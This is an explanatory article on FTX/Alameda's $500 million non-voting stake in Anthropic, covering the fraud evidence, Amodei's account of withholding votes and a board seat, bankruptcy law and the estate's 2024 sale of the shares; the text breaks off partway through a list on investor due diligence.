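# Anthropic's response to the FTX collapse and the non-voting Alameda stake

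## Alameda's investment in Anthropic and the failure of FTX

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. In October 2021, before it had released Claude, it received $500 million from an investment company controlled by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt thirteen months later with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and the Anthropic shares became one of the most valuable assets left for its creditors. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that he saw warning signs, gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. How useful those terms were to Anthropic depends on the details of the deal, which take some work to reconstruct.

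### The companies

Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic with five others at the beginning of 2021, after leaving the AI company OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this means it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its first large funding round, the Series A, raised $124 million in 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Both men are well-known funders in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to help the most people and counts uncontrolled AI among the threats to humanity.

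Bankman-Fried presented himself as an effective altruist too. Mutual acquaintances put him in touch with Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, according to Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026), which relies on *New York Times* reporting.

By then Bankman-Fried had two businesses. Alameda Research, which he co-founded in 2017, traded cryptocurrencies, often by buying a coin in one market and selling it for more in another. FTX, which followed in 2019, was a marketplace where customers deposited money and coins and traded with one another. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the opinion in which a federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction, gives the fullest official account of how the two businesses were connected. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, ready to buy and sell so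 that other customers could always find someone to trade with. In return, FTX gave Alameda a large line of credit and let its account fall below zero. Gary Wang, FTX's technology chief, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges into the exchange's software that let Alameda draw up to $65 billion. Bankman-Fried gave up the title of chief executive at Alameda in 2021, but neither side in the criminal case disputed that he controlled both firms.

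### The purchase

The legal buyer of the Anthropic shares was a subsidiary called Clifton Bay. It paid $500 million in October 2021, according to a February 2024 motion by the bankrupt FTX companies, as reported by the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained. Press accounts attribute the investment to FTX, Alameda or Bankman-Fried. The distinction matters to bankruptcy lawyers but matters less for the question of whom Anthropic was dealing with, since Bankman-Fried controlled all of the companies.

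Anthropic announced the round on 29 April 2022, the date of SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Anthropic described a $580 million Series B led by "Sam Bankman-Fried, CEO of FTX", and did not mention Alameda or Clifton Bay. The other investors it named were Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda; Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering; Jim McClave; Tallinn; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Clifton Bay invested $500 million, 86% of the round, so these five together invested at most $80 million. Anthropic did not publish their individual amounts.

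Singh said under cross-examination that he had also helped to assess Anthropic before FTX made its larger investment, and that he had wanted to make a separate investment or donation of his own, according to crypto.news' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s trial day 10*. Bankman-Fried's side therefore did some vetting of Anthropic, though whether Anthropic vetted them is a separate question.

The two dates given for the investment refer to different events. Clifton Bay paid in October 2021, and Anthropic announced the round publicly in April 2022. Start-ups often announce a round some time after the first money arrives, and investors can join a round in stages. Anthropic's announcement gives no payment dates, so it is unclear whether the remaining $80 million also arrived in October. October 2021 is the relevant date for judging what Anthropic could have learned about its investor beforehand.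 Crypto prices were then near their peak, and Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, on paper, by more than $40 billion.

The sum was enormous for Anthropic, at four times its entire Series A. The company still had only about 40 employees in April 2022.

### What the stake consisted of

A share in a company usually combines a claim on the company's value with a vote in shareholder decisions, above all the election of the board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest transactions. Companies can separate the two rights, which lets them sell an investor a large economic interest with very little say in decisions. In the share structure that Anthropic set out for its 2026 stock market listing, each Class A share has one vote. Class N shares have no votes except where the law requires them, but otherwise carry the same rights as Class A shares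 apart from conversion. Class T shares carry no claim on the company's money, but their holders can elect a majority of the directors. These classes date from long after Bankman-Fried's investment and do not show its terms.

A board seat is separate from the voting rights attached to shares. Large investors in a start-up often negotiate a seat by contract, which gives them regular access to confidential information and a say in board discussions, however many votes their shares carry. An investor can also hold voting shares without a seat.

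According to Huxiu, Clifton Bay held 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock, which works out to about $11.23 a share. If a company is sold or closes down, holders of preferred stock are paid before holders of common stock, who are typically the founders and employees. The usual terms return the preferred investors' original purchase price first. If Anthropic had failed in the summer of 2022 and sold its remaining assets for $400 million, the Series A and Series B investors would have had a prior claim to $704 million on those terms, and the founders would have received nothing. Preferred shares in start-ups commonly vote alongside common stock, but the term doesn't specify voting rights, so it neither supports nor contradicts Amodei's statement that the stake was non-voting.

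Huxiu reports that the stake was about 13.56% of Anthropic, while Grigera Naón, again citing the *New York Times*, gives 13.5%. If $500 million bought 13.56%, Anthropic was worth roughly $3.7 billion ($500 million divided by 0.1356), including the money it had just raised. Anthropic's announcement gave neither a percentage nor a valuation, so the accuracy of this estimate depends on the press reports.

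Clifton Bay sold no shares, but its percentage then shrank through dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares and each existing share becomes a smaller part of the total. Unchained reported that by January 2024, Anthropic's later funding rounds had reduced the stake to 7.84% on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued. If the earlier percentage was calculated the same way, the total had grown from about 328 million shares to about 568 million. Dilution does not necessarily reduce the value of a stake. In December 2023, Anthropic was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $18.4 billion, at which 7.84% would be worth about $1.4 billion, nearly three times what Clifton Bay had paid.

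### The collapse

Alameda kept most of its wealth in cryptocurrency and had borrowed heavily. When interest rates rose and crypto prices fell in 2022, its net worth dropped from a peak of more than $40 billion to around $10 billion by June, and lenders began to ask for their money back. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' funds. White's *The FTX trial, day six* reports her testimony that the fundamental problem was having borrowed billions that lenders could recall at any time and put them into investments that Alameda could not quickly sell. Shares in a private company such as Anthropic were one such investment, so however promising they were, they could not fund customers' immediate withdrawals.

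On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within days FTX could not pay them. On 11 November, John Ray replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive and FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to Grigera Naón, customer accounts were short by $8 billion.

Clifton Bay was among the companies that entered bankruptcy. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing creates an "estate" that includes every legal or financial interest the company holds at that moment, so its Anthropic shares became part of the estate. Anthropic did not have to issue, cancel or buy back any shares. Ray's team, supervised by a court in Delaware, took control of Clifton Bay's stake and sold it in 2024 to raise money for creditors.

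Some customers contested the estate's right to sell the Anthropic shares. In February 2024, Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024), in *Limited Objection*, argued that FTX had bought the shares with money stolen from its customers, so the shares belonged to the customers and the estate could not sell them. They relied largely on evidence from the criminal trial four months earlier.

### Whose money it was

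That evidence came mainly from Peter Easton, a University of Notre Dame accounting professor whom the Justice Department had hired to trace the funds. When prosecutors asked whether FTX had ever spent its users' deposits, he answered "Oh, yes", according to CoinDesk's *‘Oh, Yes’* (2023). They then asked about particular investments, including Anthropic, and he said the money "must have come from customer funds", DL News reported.

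Easton later presented his method at an accounting conference, in the slides *FTX Failure*. He compared the amount of ordinary currency that customers believed they had on deposit, taken from FTX's own database, with the balances of the FTX and Alameda bank accounts that should have held it. In June 2022 customers were owed $11.3 billion and the accounts contained $2.3 billion. Easton used bank records to sort the spending of the missing $9 billion by recipient. His list includes $500 million for Anthropic, along with $600 million for the investment firm K5, $228.5 million for real estate and $100 million for a company called Dave.

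The evidence ties customers' money less firmly to Anthropic than to the trading firm Modulo Capital. The accounts mixed customers' deposits with other money, which made it hard to tell whose money funded a particular investment. Easton could trace the money for Modulo because an Alameda account received $50 million of customer money on 27 June 2022, and 31 seconds later almost exactly that sum left for Modulo. The same slides show no such payment trail for Anthropic, which appears as a single entry in the June 2022 total. According to Unchained's report from the courtroom, Easton attributed all of the Modulo investment to customers, but the report lists Anthropic among investments for which "either a part or all" of the money was theirs.

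Kavuri and other customers who objected to the sale cited the trial transcript as evidence that $500 million in customer deposits, the full price of the stake, went to Anthropic. They also quoted the estate's statement to the bankruptcy court that FTX's ventures were "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds". They claimed that Bankman-Fried admitted this on the witness stand, but that is their lawyers' reading of his testimony. In Parker's account of the trial, Bankman-Fried told the jury that he did not take customer funds and had believed Alameda could repay what it owed.

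It is safe to conclude that customers' money paid for a large part of the Anthropic shares, and quite possibly all of them. The verdict is only limited evidence of this, because the jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, none of which concerned the Anthropic purchase alone. Anthropic was not a defendant.

### Why the later profit did not matter

By the time of the trial, the investment looked highly successful. Amazon had just promised Anthropic billions of dollars, and Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to tell the jury about the investment's success. They argued that Alameda invested as venture funds do, expecting a few great successes to pay for many failures, and that Anthropic was one of those successes. Prosecutors replied that the jury might conclude that taking the money was acceptable if the investments succeeded.

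Judge Lewis Kaplan sided with the prosecutors on 11 October 2023. According to White, he drew a comparison with a man who robs the Federal Reserve Bank of a million dollars, spends it all on lottery tickets and happens to win, but has still committed the robbery. Kaplan allowed the defence to call a qualified witness on how venture investing works in general, but Blockworks' *Thai sex workers, Chinese bribes, and Signal messages* confirms that he barred evidence about the Anthropic investment itself.

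Kaplan held, and the appeals court agreed, that the crime was complete once FTX customers' money went to Alameda under false assurances. Depriving someone of money by deceit is fraud even if the deprivation is temporary and the person responsible sincerely means to pay it back. The purchase made with the money, and its value two years later, came after the offence and so did not change whether it was fraud.

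Bankman-Fried tried again on appeal, telling the judges that his $500 million in Anthropic would come to be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried’s bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. By then the Supreme Court had held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person who uses a material lie to obtain someone's property commits fraud even without intending to leave the victim poorer. Parker relied on that decision in June 2026 and called any rise in the assets' value irrelevant to guilt.

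White writes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that the Anthropic shares "substantially helped to fund restitution" to FTX's customers.

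## What Anthropic has said about Bankman-Fried's investment

Anthropic has said little in public about Bankman-Fried since FTX failed. The fullest explanation of how it handled his investment comes from Amodei, in an interview published in July 2025, nearly four years after Clifton Bay paid for the shares. When Anthropic announced its Series B round in April 2022, before the collapse, it named Bankman-Fried as the leader of the round but did not mention voting rights or a board seat.

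### November and December 2022

No statement by Anthropic from the weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy has turned up, so it is unclear whether the company commented publicly. It may have answered a reporter's question, or written privately to its staff and other investors.

FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's December 2022 summary of a *New York Times* investigation. Anthropic's $500 million made up nearly all of that. People associated with the recipients told the *Times* anonymously that they feared clawback, a legal demand by a bankrupt company's managers for the return of money it had paid out.

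DeepLearning.AI's summary does not say whether any of these people worked at Anthropic, so their fears can't be treated as the company's view. Many of the other recipients had also received grants, whereas Anthropic had issued shares in return for its money. Cornell University had received a $1.5 million grant for research, and the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, had received a $1.25 million grant. The summary includes no comment from Anthropic, but it is so short that it would probably have left out a refusal to comment.

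After the collapse, some outsiders wondered publicly whether FTX and Alameda held more than half of the votes in Anthropic, and who would end up in control if they did. They could not easily rule this out because Anthropic had not disclosed the size of the stake. If the shares carried no votes, Anthropic could have settled the matter by saying so, unless a confidentiality agreement prevented it. A statement from 2022 would also be better evidence of the terms than a recollection from 2025.

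### 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's earliest documented response came in June 2023, when it declined to comment for Semafor's *FTX's big AI bet could help bail out customers*. The article reported that bankers were discussing whether to sell all of FTX's Anthropic shares at once or keep some in case AI valuations continued to rise. FTX and the investment bank Perella Weinberg also declined to comment.

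At that point, the basic facts of the deal were uncertain. Semafor wrote that FTX appeared to have owned $500 million of Anthropic stock when it went bankrupt. It said it was unclear how Bankman-Fried had arrived at that valuation, but the figure was the purchase price.

Anthropic had ordinary reasons not to comment. Someone else owned the shares and was preparing to sell them under court supervision, and Bankman-Fried's criminal trial was four months away. Anthropic had also just raised $750 million over several months, and would have gained little from reminding new investors about Bankman-Fried. Its refusal to comment is therefore not evidence about the terms of the shares or what its founders had thought of him.

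Bankman-Fried's trial was unlikely to clarify the terms of the investment, because both sides could argue about whether he had defrauded FTX's customers without establishing who had votes or a board seat at Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders gave many interviews in 2023 and 2024, but it is unclear whether any of them explained the deal then, so the 2025 account may not be the first. An earlier account would be especially useful if it predated the guilty verdict in November 2023 or described the warning signs.

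### Amodei's account of July 2025

In July 2025, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz published a long profile of Amodei in his newsletter, Big Technology, based on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. In a short passage about Bankman-Fried, Kantrowitz describes him as one of several effective altruists who invested in Anthropic early, "when the movement and company were close", and then gives Amodei's explanation.

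Amodei said Bankman-Fried was a good fit because he was bullish on AI and interested in safety. But Amodei saw enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. He said Bankman-Fried's behaviour turned out to be "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever ...".

Only the last remark is a direct quotation. Kantrowitz paraphrased the rest, including the part about the shares, so "red flags" may be his phrase or Amodei's. He said the full conversation would appear on his podcast the next day, and a recording would be a better source for Amodei's exact words.

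Bankman-Fried's interest in AI safety is the easiest part of this account to support. The Future Fund, which FTX executives launched in 2022 to make grants, earmarked $30 million for AI safety, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. Grigera Naón, citing the *New York Times*, also reports that Bankman-Fried and Amodei shared concerns about the risks of powerful AI. The Future Fund made its grants after the purchase of the Anthropic stake, so they show a continuing interest but can't establish what Amodei knew in 2021.

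The red flags are much harder to assess, because Amodei does not say what they were. He might have been worried about how Bankman-Fried treated people, how much risk he took, or how closely Alameda and FTX were connected. Or he might have thought that a crypto billionaire in his twenties was a poor choice of director. Only some of these concerns would have pointed towards the fraud.

Amodei also doesn't say when he noticed the warning signs or whether anyone else at Anthropic did. If they were the reason Bankman-Fried's shares had no votes, Amodei must have seen them by October 2021, when Clifton Bay paid. Anything he learned in the six months between the payment and the public announcement could have influenced a decision about the board, but not his original decision to sell non-voting shares. Kantrowitz quotes none of the other founders on this. Jack Clark, a co-founder who talks elsewhere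 in the profile about Anthropic's early days, would be an obvious person to ask.

It is also unclear whether Bankman-Fried wanted a board seat. "Keeping him off the board" could mean that he asked for a seat and Amodei refused, or that Amodei never offered one and Bankman-Fried did not object. A refusal would be stronger evidence of distrust, since it would have risked the whole investment.

Amodei says that the shares had no votes and that he chose this arrangement because he distrusted Bankman-Fried. The first claim is fairly credible even coming from him alone. Share terms are written down, and the FTX estate and the investors who bought the stake in 2024 had every reason to read them, so inventing a term would have been a foolish risk. The second claim rests on his memory unless he recorded his reason at the time, for instance in an email or a note to the board.

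There are good reasons to be cautious about that memory. By 2025 Bankman-Fried was widely known to be a criminal, and people who know how something turned out tend to remember being more suspicious than they were. Amodei also had an interest in appearing careful, as the head of a company that markets itself on safety. In the same profile, while explaining why he left OpenAI, he says that the leaders of a company "have to be trustworthy people". His account of taking Bankman-Fried's money but refusing him any power fits that principle well. He may have acted on the principle in 2021, or it may have shaped how he later remembered the deal.

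On the other hand, the account is not entirely flattering to Amodei. He admitted that he had doubts about Bankman-Fried and took the money anyway, which raises the question of whether he should have looked further. He could have said that Bankman-Fried fooled him, as he fooled many experienced investors. People seldom volunteer false details that make them look bad, so it is reasonable to believe that Amodei had some reservations about Bankman-Fried in 2021.

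It is unknown how serious Amodei's concerns about Bankman-Fried were. When he says that the later conduct was far worse than he had imagined, he implies that he had imagined something bad, but it could have been anything from recklessness to an embarrassing public scandal. He is denying that he foresaw what happened at FTX, so the interview is not evidence that he had detected the fraud.

Amodei also leaves out how badly Anthropic needed the money. Kantrowitz writes that the founders knew they would need billions of dollars for their plans, and before Bankman-Fried they had raised $124 million. "A good fit" explains why Bankman-Fried was an attractive investor, but a shortage of other people willing to invest $500 million may have mattered as much.

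### The 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. The opening pages of its registration statement, which set out the company's ownership and share classes, do not mention FTX, Alameda or Bankman-Fried. This is unsurprising, since the FTX estate had sold its shares two years earlier. American rules require a company going public to list its private share sales from the previous three years, and Clifton Bay had bought its shares five years before the filing.

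The filing does show that non-voting shares are weak evidence of distrust. In it, Anthropic states that holders of its current non-voting stock, Class N, are "primarily strategic business partners". Those shares generally gain a vote if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company may withhold votes from a large investor for many reasons, such as keeping control with its founders or avoiding the appearance that a business partner runs it. So even a document proving that Bankman-Fried's shares had no votes would not prove Amodei's explanation of why.

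Bankman-Fried, by then serving a 25-year prison sentence, gave his view in a *New York Times* interview published on 16 November 2026, two days before Anthropic was due to price its shares. According to Grigera Naón, he expressed frustration that the estate had sold the Anthropic stake, and criticised the administrators who took over FTX. The proposed share price valued Anthropic at up to about $1.4 trillion, so the estate had missed a very large gain by selling. Bankman-Fried's complaint also supports the argument he has made since his trial that his investments were sound.

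Grigera Naón reports nothing from Bankman-Fried about votes or a board seat. As the other party to the deal, he could say whether he asked for either and what reason Amodei gave for refusing. But he has been convicted of fraud and is still defending his record, so his account would need documents to support it. Her article contains no reply from Anthropic. The company had a particular reason to say little that week, because American securities law limits what a company can say in public while it is offering shares for sale.

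## What the missing vote and board seat protected Anthropic from

Withholding votes and a board seat from an investor limits its influence over a company but does little to protect the company's finances, legal position or reputation, all of which were at risk when FTX failed. Anthropic got through the bankruptcy without visible lasting damage, mostly because it had sold shares rather than borrowed the money, and the shares then rose in value. The lack of voting rights probably mattered most after November 2022, when it kept the FTX estate from having a say in Anthropic's next funding rounds.

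### Evidence that the shares had no vote

Two other sources support Amodei's account. Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor*, a repost of a March 2024 CNBC story, cites unnamed people familiar with the estate's sale who described the shares as having no voting rights. They may have been bankers or possible buyers who had seen the terms, and they spoke sixteen months before Amodei's interview appeared. One of Anthropic's Series A investors also wrote in an online discussion that FTX bought non-voting shares. An early investor is in a good position to know, although the remark was only a brief correction to someone else's post.

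CNBC called the shares "class B", but "class" was probably a slip, since the stake consisted of Series B preferred stock. If the whole Series B was non-voting, Tallinn and the other investors in the round had no votes either, and the restriction looks less like a precaution against Bankman-Fried, though Anthropic might still have designed the round around its largest investor. Amodei's explanation is more convincing if only Clifton Bay's shares lacked votes.

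The best place to check is Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each kind of share and which the company must file with Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post from mid-2024, quotes parts of it. The quoted parts mention "Non-Voting Preferred Stock", which carries no vote in general shareholder votes, but do not list the series in that category. The post's author adds in a comment that some Series C shares have votes and others do not, so the category could exist without including Series B. The opening pages of Anthropic's 2026 registration statement describe only common stock, so they don't help.

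So Clifton Bay very likely had no vote in ordinary shareholder decisions. Anyone can order the full certificate from Delaware, and its definition of the non-voting category should settle the point.

### Influence

If the shares had carried ordinary votes, Clifton Bay, with 13.56% of the total, would have needed about 42% of the remaining shares to win a majority. The five smaller investors in the round, two of whom worked for Bankman-Fried, together held at most about 2.2% of the company, assuming they paid the same price per share. The other shareholders could have comfortably outvoted Bankman-Fried, so the non-voting term gave Anthropic very little protection in a general vote.

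A vote by the Series B investors alone would have been far more dangerous. Start-up investors often negotiate a rule that a majority of their series must approve certain steps, such as selling the company or creating shares that rank ahead of theirs. Clifton Bay had supplied 86% of the round, so with voting shares it could have blocked any such step by itself.

At some companies, all the preferred investors vote together instead. Clifton Bay would probably have had less power then, because the Series A investors had presumably received more shares for each dollar. But it would still have held a majority of the preferred stock unless the Series A price was below about $3.31 a share.

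A veto would have become a bigger problem after the bankruptcy, because John Ray's team would have acquired it with the shares. Ray's duty was to creditors, who had no reason to care about Anthropic's plans. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a broker's list of the company's funding rounds, shows a Series C in May 2023 and a further sale of shares to Google that October. A start-up usually has to amend its certificate of incorporation to create each new series of preferred stock. With a veto over such amendments, the estate could have refused consent when Anthropic needed money, until someone bought the estate's shares at a good price.

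The missing vote may not have removed that danger, because an investor with non-voting shares can still have a contractual veto over particular company decisions. Amodei did not say whether Bankman-Fried had one.

Delaware law also gives non-voting shareholders some votes that a company cannot take away. Under section 242(b)(2) of the state's corporation law, a class of shares votes separately on any amendment to the certificate that would change the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. If the amendment harms only one series within the class, that series votes separately. So if Anthropic had tried to halve the amount Series B investors would receive first in a sale of the company, without changing other investors' claims, Clifton Bay could have stopped it.

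Delaware courts read this rule narrowly. They have long held that a company does not change the rights of existing shares merely by creating new ones that rank ahead of them, so the law alone would not have let Clifton Bay block the Series C. In January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the narrow reading in a case about Fox and Snap. It held that non-voting shareholders were not entitled to a class vote on an amendment shielding company officers from some lawsuits, because the amendment did not affect any right peculiar to their class. Section 242(b)(2) also gives a class a vote on changes to its authorised number of shares, but a company can opt out of that part in its certificate, and start-ups commonly do.

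The missing board seat kept Bankman-Fried away from confidential plans and board discussions. If he had been a director in November 2022, Anthropic would have had to remove him or wait for him to resign during a criminal investigation. If Clifton Bay had held a contractual right to choose a director, Ray's team might have been able to name a replacement. Under Delaware law, a shareholder without a seat can still ask to inspect some company records, but it must give a proper purpose and often has to go to court.

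Withholding a vote and a board seat could do little to limit influence that came from money. Clifton Bay had supplied about 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, and in early 2022 Bankman-Fried seemed able to supply much more. Founders tend to listen to such an investor even when he has no formal power. No attempt by Bankman-Fried to steer Anthropic's decisions is known, but conversations between founders and investors rarely become public.

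### Finances

FTX's failure did not oblige Anthropic to repay anything. If Alameda had lent the $500 million, its new managers could have demanded repayment when the loan fell due, and perhaps earlier. The money bought shares instead, and a shareholder can normally get cash back only by selling its shares, receiving a dividend or waiting for a sale of the whole company. The bankruptcy estate took over whatever rights Clifton Bay had held, which almost certainly did not include a right to a refund.

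Some preferred shares let investors make the company buy them back after a number of years, though this is unusual in American start-ups. According to Forge Global, investors in Anthropic's later rounds, from the Series C onwards, have the usual first claim to their purchase price and a 6% dividend that does not build up if the company skips it. If the Series B had similar terms, the estate could not have demanded regular payments either.

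Anthropic's cash was safe mainly because Clifton Bay had paid in full thirteen months before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it would have been equally safe if the shares had carried votes. Investors sometimes pay a large commitment in instalments, and Anthropic would have had a budget shortfall if half the money had still been outstanding. Anthropic did lose the chance of further money from Bankman-Fried, and non-voting shares could not make up for that.

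### Legal trouble

The more serious threat to the $500 million was a lawsuit. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's managers recover some payments it made before it collapsed, so that an owner cannot empty the company at its creditors' expense. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code covers payments made in the two years before the filing, and Clifton Bay paid Anthropic well within that period.

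The section gives the managers two ways to challenge a payment. They can show that the company paid with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Or, without proving bad intent, they can show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was in financial trouble, for instance because it was insolvent. The second would have been hard to prove against Anthropic, because Clifton Bay had received shares at a price that other investors also accepted, and Alameda looked enormously rich on paper in October 2021.

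A claim based on intent would have had better prospects, given what the criminal trial revealed about the use of customers' money. Anthropic would have needed the defence in section 548(c), which lets a recipient that took a payment "for value and in good faith" keep it to the extent of the value it gave, in this case the shares. FTX's grant recipients had a weaker defence because they had usually given nothing of financial value. If the estate had argued that the money came from FTX and only passed through Clifton Bay, Anthropic could have used the similar defence that section 550(b) gives later recipients.

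Amodei's account could have caused Anthropic trouble on the question of good faith. Courts commonly ask whether the recipient knew of facts that would have made a reasonable person investigate, and whether an investigation would have uncovered the fraud. A lawyer for the estate would have wanted to know which red flags Amodei saw. Doubts about Bankman-Fried's judgement or manners would probably not have defeated the defence, but a suspicion that Alameda was using FTX customers' deposits might have. Giving Bankman-Fried non-voting shares would not have helped Anthropic in such a case, and the reason for doing so could have been used as evidence against it.

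No lawsuit by the estate against Anthropic has come to light, and the usual two-year deadline for bringing one passed in November 2024. The estate did sue other recipients of Alameda's money, including the investment firm K5 and its founders, whom it sued for about $700 million in June 2023. It had a reason not to sue Anthropic, because cancelling the purchase would have meant returning the shares for $500 million, which was $836 million less than it eventually sold them for. If Anthropic's value had collapsed instead, creditors would have had a strong reason to try to recover the cash, and a court might have had to decide whether Amodei acted in good faith.

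The customers who objected to the sale in February 2024 wanted the shares and did not ask Anthropic for money. There is no known prominent public call for Anthropic to return the $500 million, and by 2024 creditors would have lost money by exchanging the shares for that sum.

### Reputation

Share terms can protect a company's reputation only if people know about them. Anthropic's Series B announcement linked the company to Bankman-Fried but didn't mention that he had no vote. The non-voting term became widely known only with the CNBC story in March 2024, after a jury had convicted him. Even then, it was no defense against the most damaging point, that Anthropic had built its early models with money that largely belonged to FTX's customers.

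Keeping Bankman-Fried off the board probably helped Anthropic more than denying him a vote. Had he been a director when he was arrested, Anthropic would have had to explain what he did there and what his colleagues knew, and reporters would have returned to those questions throughout the trial. Instead, Anthropic appeared in coverage of the trial mainly as an asset that FTX had bought.

Anthropic's share price is a rough guide to how much the connection hurt the company. Forge Global lists the price in the May 2023 Series C as $11.23, exactly what Clifton Bay had paid nineteen months earlier. That is surprising, because ChatGPT had come out in between and investors were rushing into AI. Some may have been wary of a company with a bankrupt crypto firm as a major shareholder. But technology valuations had fallen since 2021, and Bankman-Fried may have paid a high price. By October 2023, when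 his trial was under way, the price had reached $30, so any harm to Anthropic's standing with investors did not last long.

### The estate's sale of the shares

Bankers explored selling the stake in mid-2023, but the estate paused the effort. At the Series C price, the shares were worth only the $500 million that Clifton Bay had paid for them. In February 2024 the estate asked the bankruptcy court to approve procedures that would let it sell at the "optimal" time, according to cryptonewz's *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024). The judge approved the procedures.

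The estate filed the terms of a first sale, worth $884 million, on 22 March. The largest buyer was ATIC, a company associated with Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. CoinDesk's *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the trading firm Jane Street agreed to buy nearly $100 million of shares, and that funds managed by Fidelity would buy nearly 1.5 million shares for over $44 million. A second sale brought the total to about $1.336 billion, according to Huxiu.

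The headline of Grigera Naón's article implies that Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried once worked, bought the whole stake. Her text refers to several big buyers, which fits the court filing. Jane Street accounted for only about 11% of the first sale. Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, also bought $50 million of the shares, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

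The estate received almost exactly $30 a share across both sales, the price Forge Global gives for most of the new shares Anthropic sold in March 2024. Buyers therefore did not demand a visible discount for the missing vote. The matching price doesn't show that a vote was worthless to them, since Amazon and Google, the best-known investors in Anthropic's own rounds at the time, did not get votes either.

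The buyers did extremely well. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-generated news report, values the former FTX stake at $43.28 billion, based on a closing price of $97.17 on 19 November 2026. That figure is correct only if each of the 44.5 million shares had since been split into ten, which almost certainly happened. Investors had paid $589.01 a share in May 2026, when Anthropic was worth $965 billion. Without a split, a price of $97.17 would have valued the company at only about $160 billion, far below the valuation of up to $1.4 trillion it sought in its listing.

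During the sale, Anthropic's influence over who bought the shares came from a separate right, which CNBC's sources said let Dario and Daniela Amodei challenge any potential investor, although they took no part in the talks with buyers. According to Newsio's repost, they told the bankers they would not accept Saudi money, and one source said Anthropic executives cited national security. They did not plan to object to other state funds, including Mubadala.

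Anthropic excluded Saudi Arabia, which suggests it thought a shareholder without votes could still do it harm. A large shareholder may seek information about the company or a closer relationship with it, and the shareholder's name may alarm governments and customers. The lack of a board seat may nevertheless have made the sale to ATIC easier, because American officials who review foreign investments in sensitive technology look closely at board seats and access to technical information. A stake that came with neither would have worried them less.

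The founders' right applied only when the shares were transferred. It gave them no say in November 2022, when Ray took control of Clifton Bay without buying any shares. Anthropic has continued to restrict who can own its stock. The Next Web reported that in 2026 Anthropic published a notice declaring sales through eight named trading platforms void, then cut the list to four after a backlash.

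## Whether Anthropic should have checked more before taking the money

Amodei's explanation of the share terms invites the criticism that, if he distrusted Bankman-Fried enough to deny him a vote, he had reason to ask where the $500 million came from. He probably should have asked, and he may have. But ordinary questions would probably not have exposed the fraud, since professional investors with far better access to FTX missed it at about the same time.

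### What companies check about their investors

Before buying into a start-up, an investor studies its accounts, contracts, technology and founders, because the investor could lose everything if the business fails. The start-up risks much less once the investor has paid, so start-ups tend to make only brief checks on investors, mostly legal formalities.

A start-up needs to know who owns and controls the company that signs the contract, and in Clifton Bay's case this was known. The start-up's lawyers check those names against the US Treasury's sanctions lists, because American companies may not do business with anyone on them. Most start-ups also sell shares under Regulation D, a set of exemptions from the rules for public offerings. They usually need a reasonable belief that each buyer is "accredited", which for an individual mostly means having a high income or net worth.

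Regulation D also has a "bad actor" rule, under which a company can lose the main exemption if certain people connected with it have a record of financial crime. The rule covers directors and anyone who holds 20% or more of the voting shares. It would have covered Bankman-Fried if he had been a director, but not as the owner of a 13.56% non-voting stake. He would have passed in 2021 anyway, since he had no convictions.

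The source of an investor's money gets less attention. Banks have a legal duty to look for signs of money laundering, but an AI start-up has no general duty of that kind. It is still illegal for a start-up to knowingly accept the proceeds of a crime, and courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. Many start-ups settle for a written assurance from the investor and rely on the banks that handle the transfer. A company can also choose to check the investor's reputation by searching court records and calling the investor's former colleagues, which is more worthwhile when one person is supplying 86% of a funding round.

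No public source describes the checks Anthropic made on Bankman-Fried, Alameda or Clifton Bay. Amodei's 2025 account covers his impression of Bankman-Fried and the terms he set, but not what Anthropic asked for or whom it called.

### The argument for investigating

The criticism of Anthropic depends on four claims:

1. Amodei saw signs serious enough to make him withhold power from Bankman-Fried.
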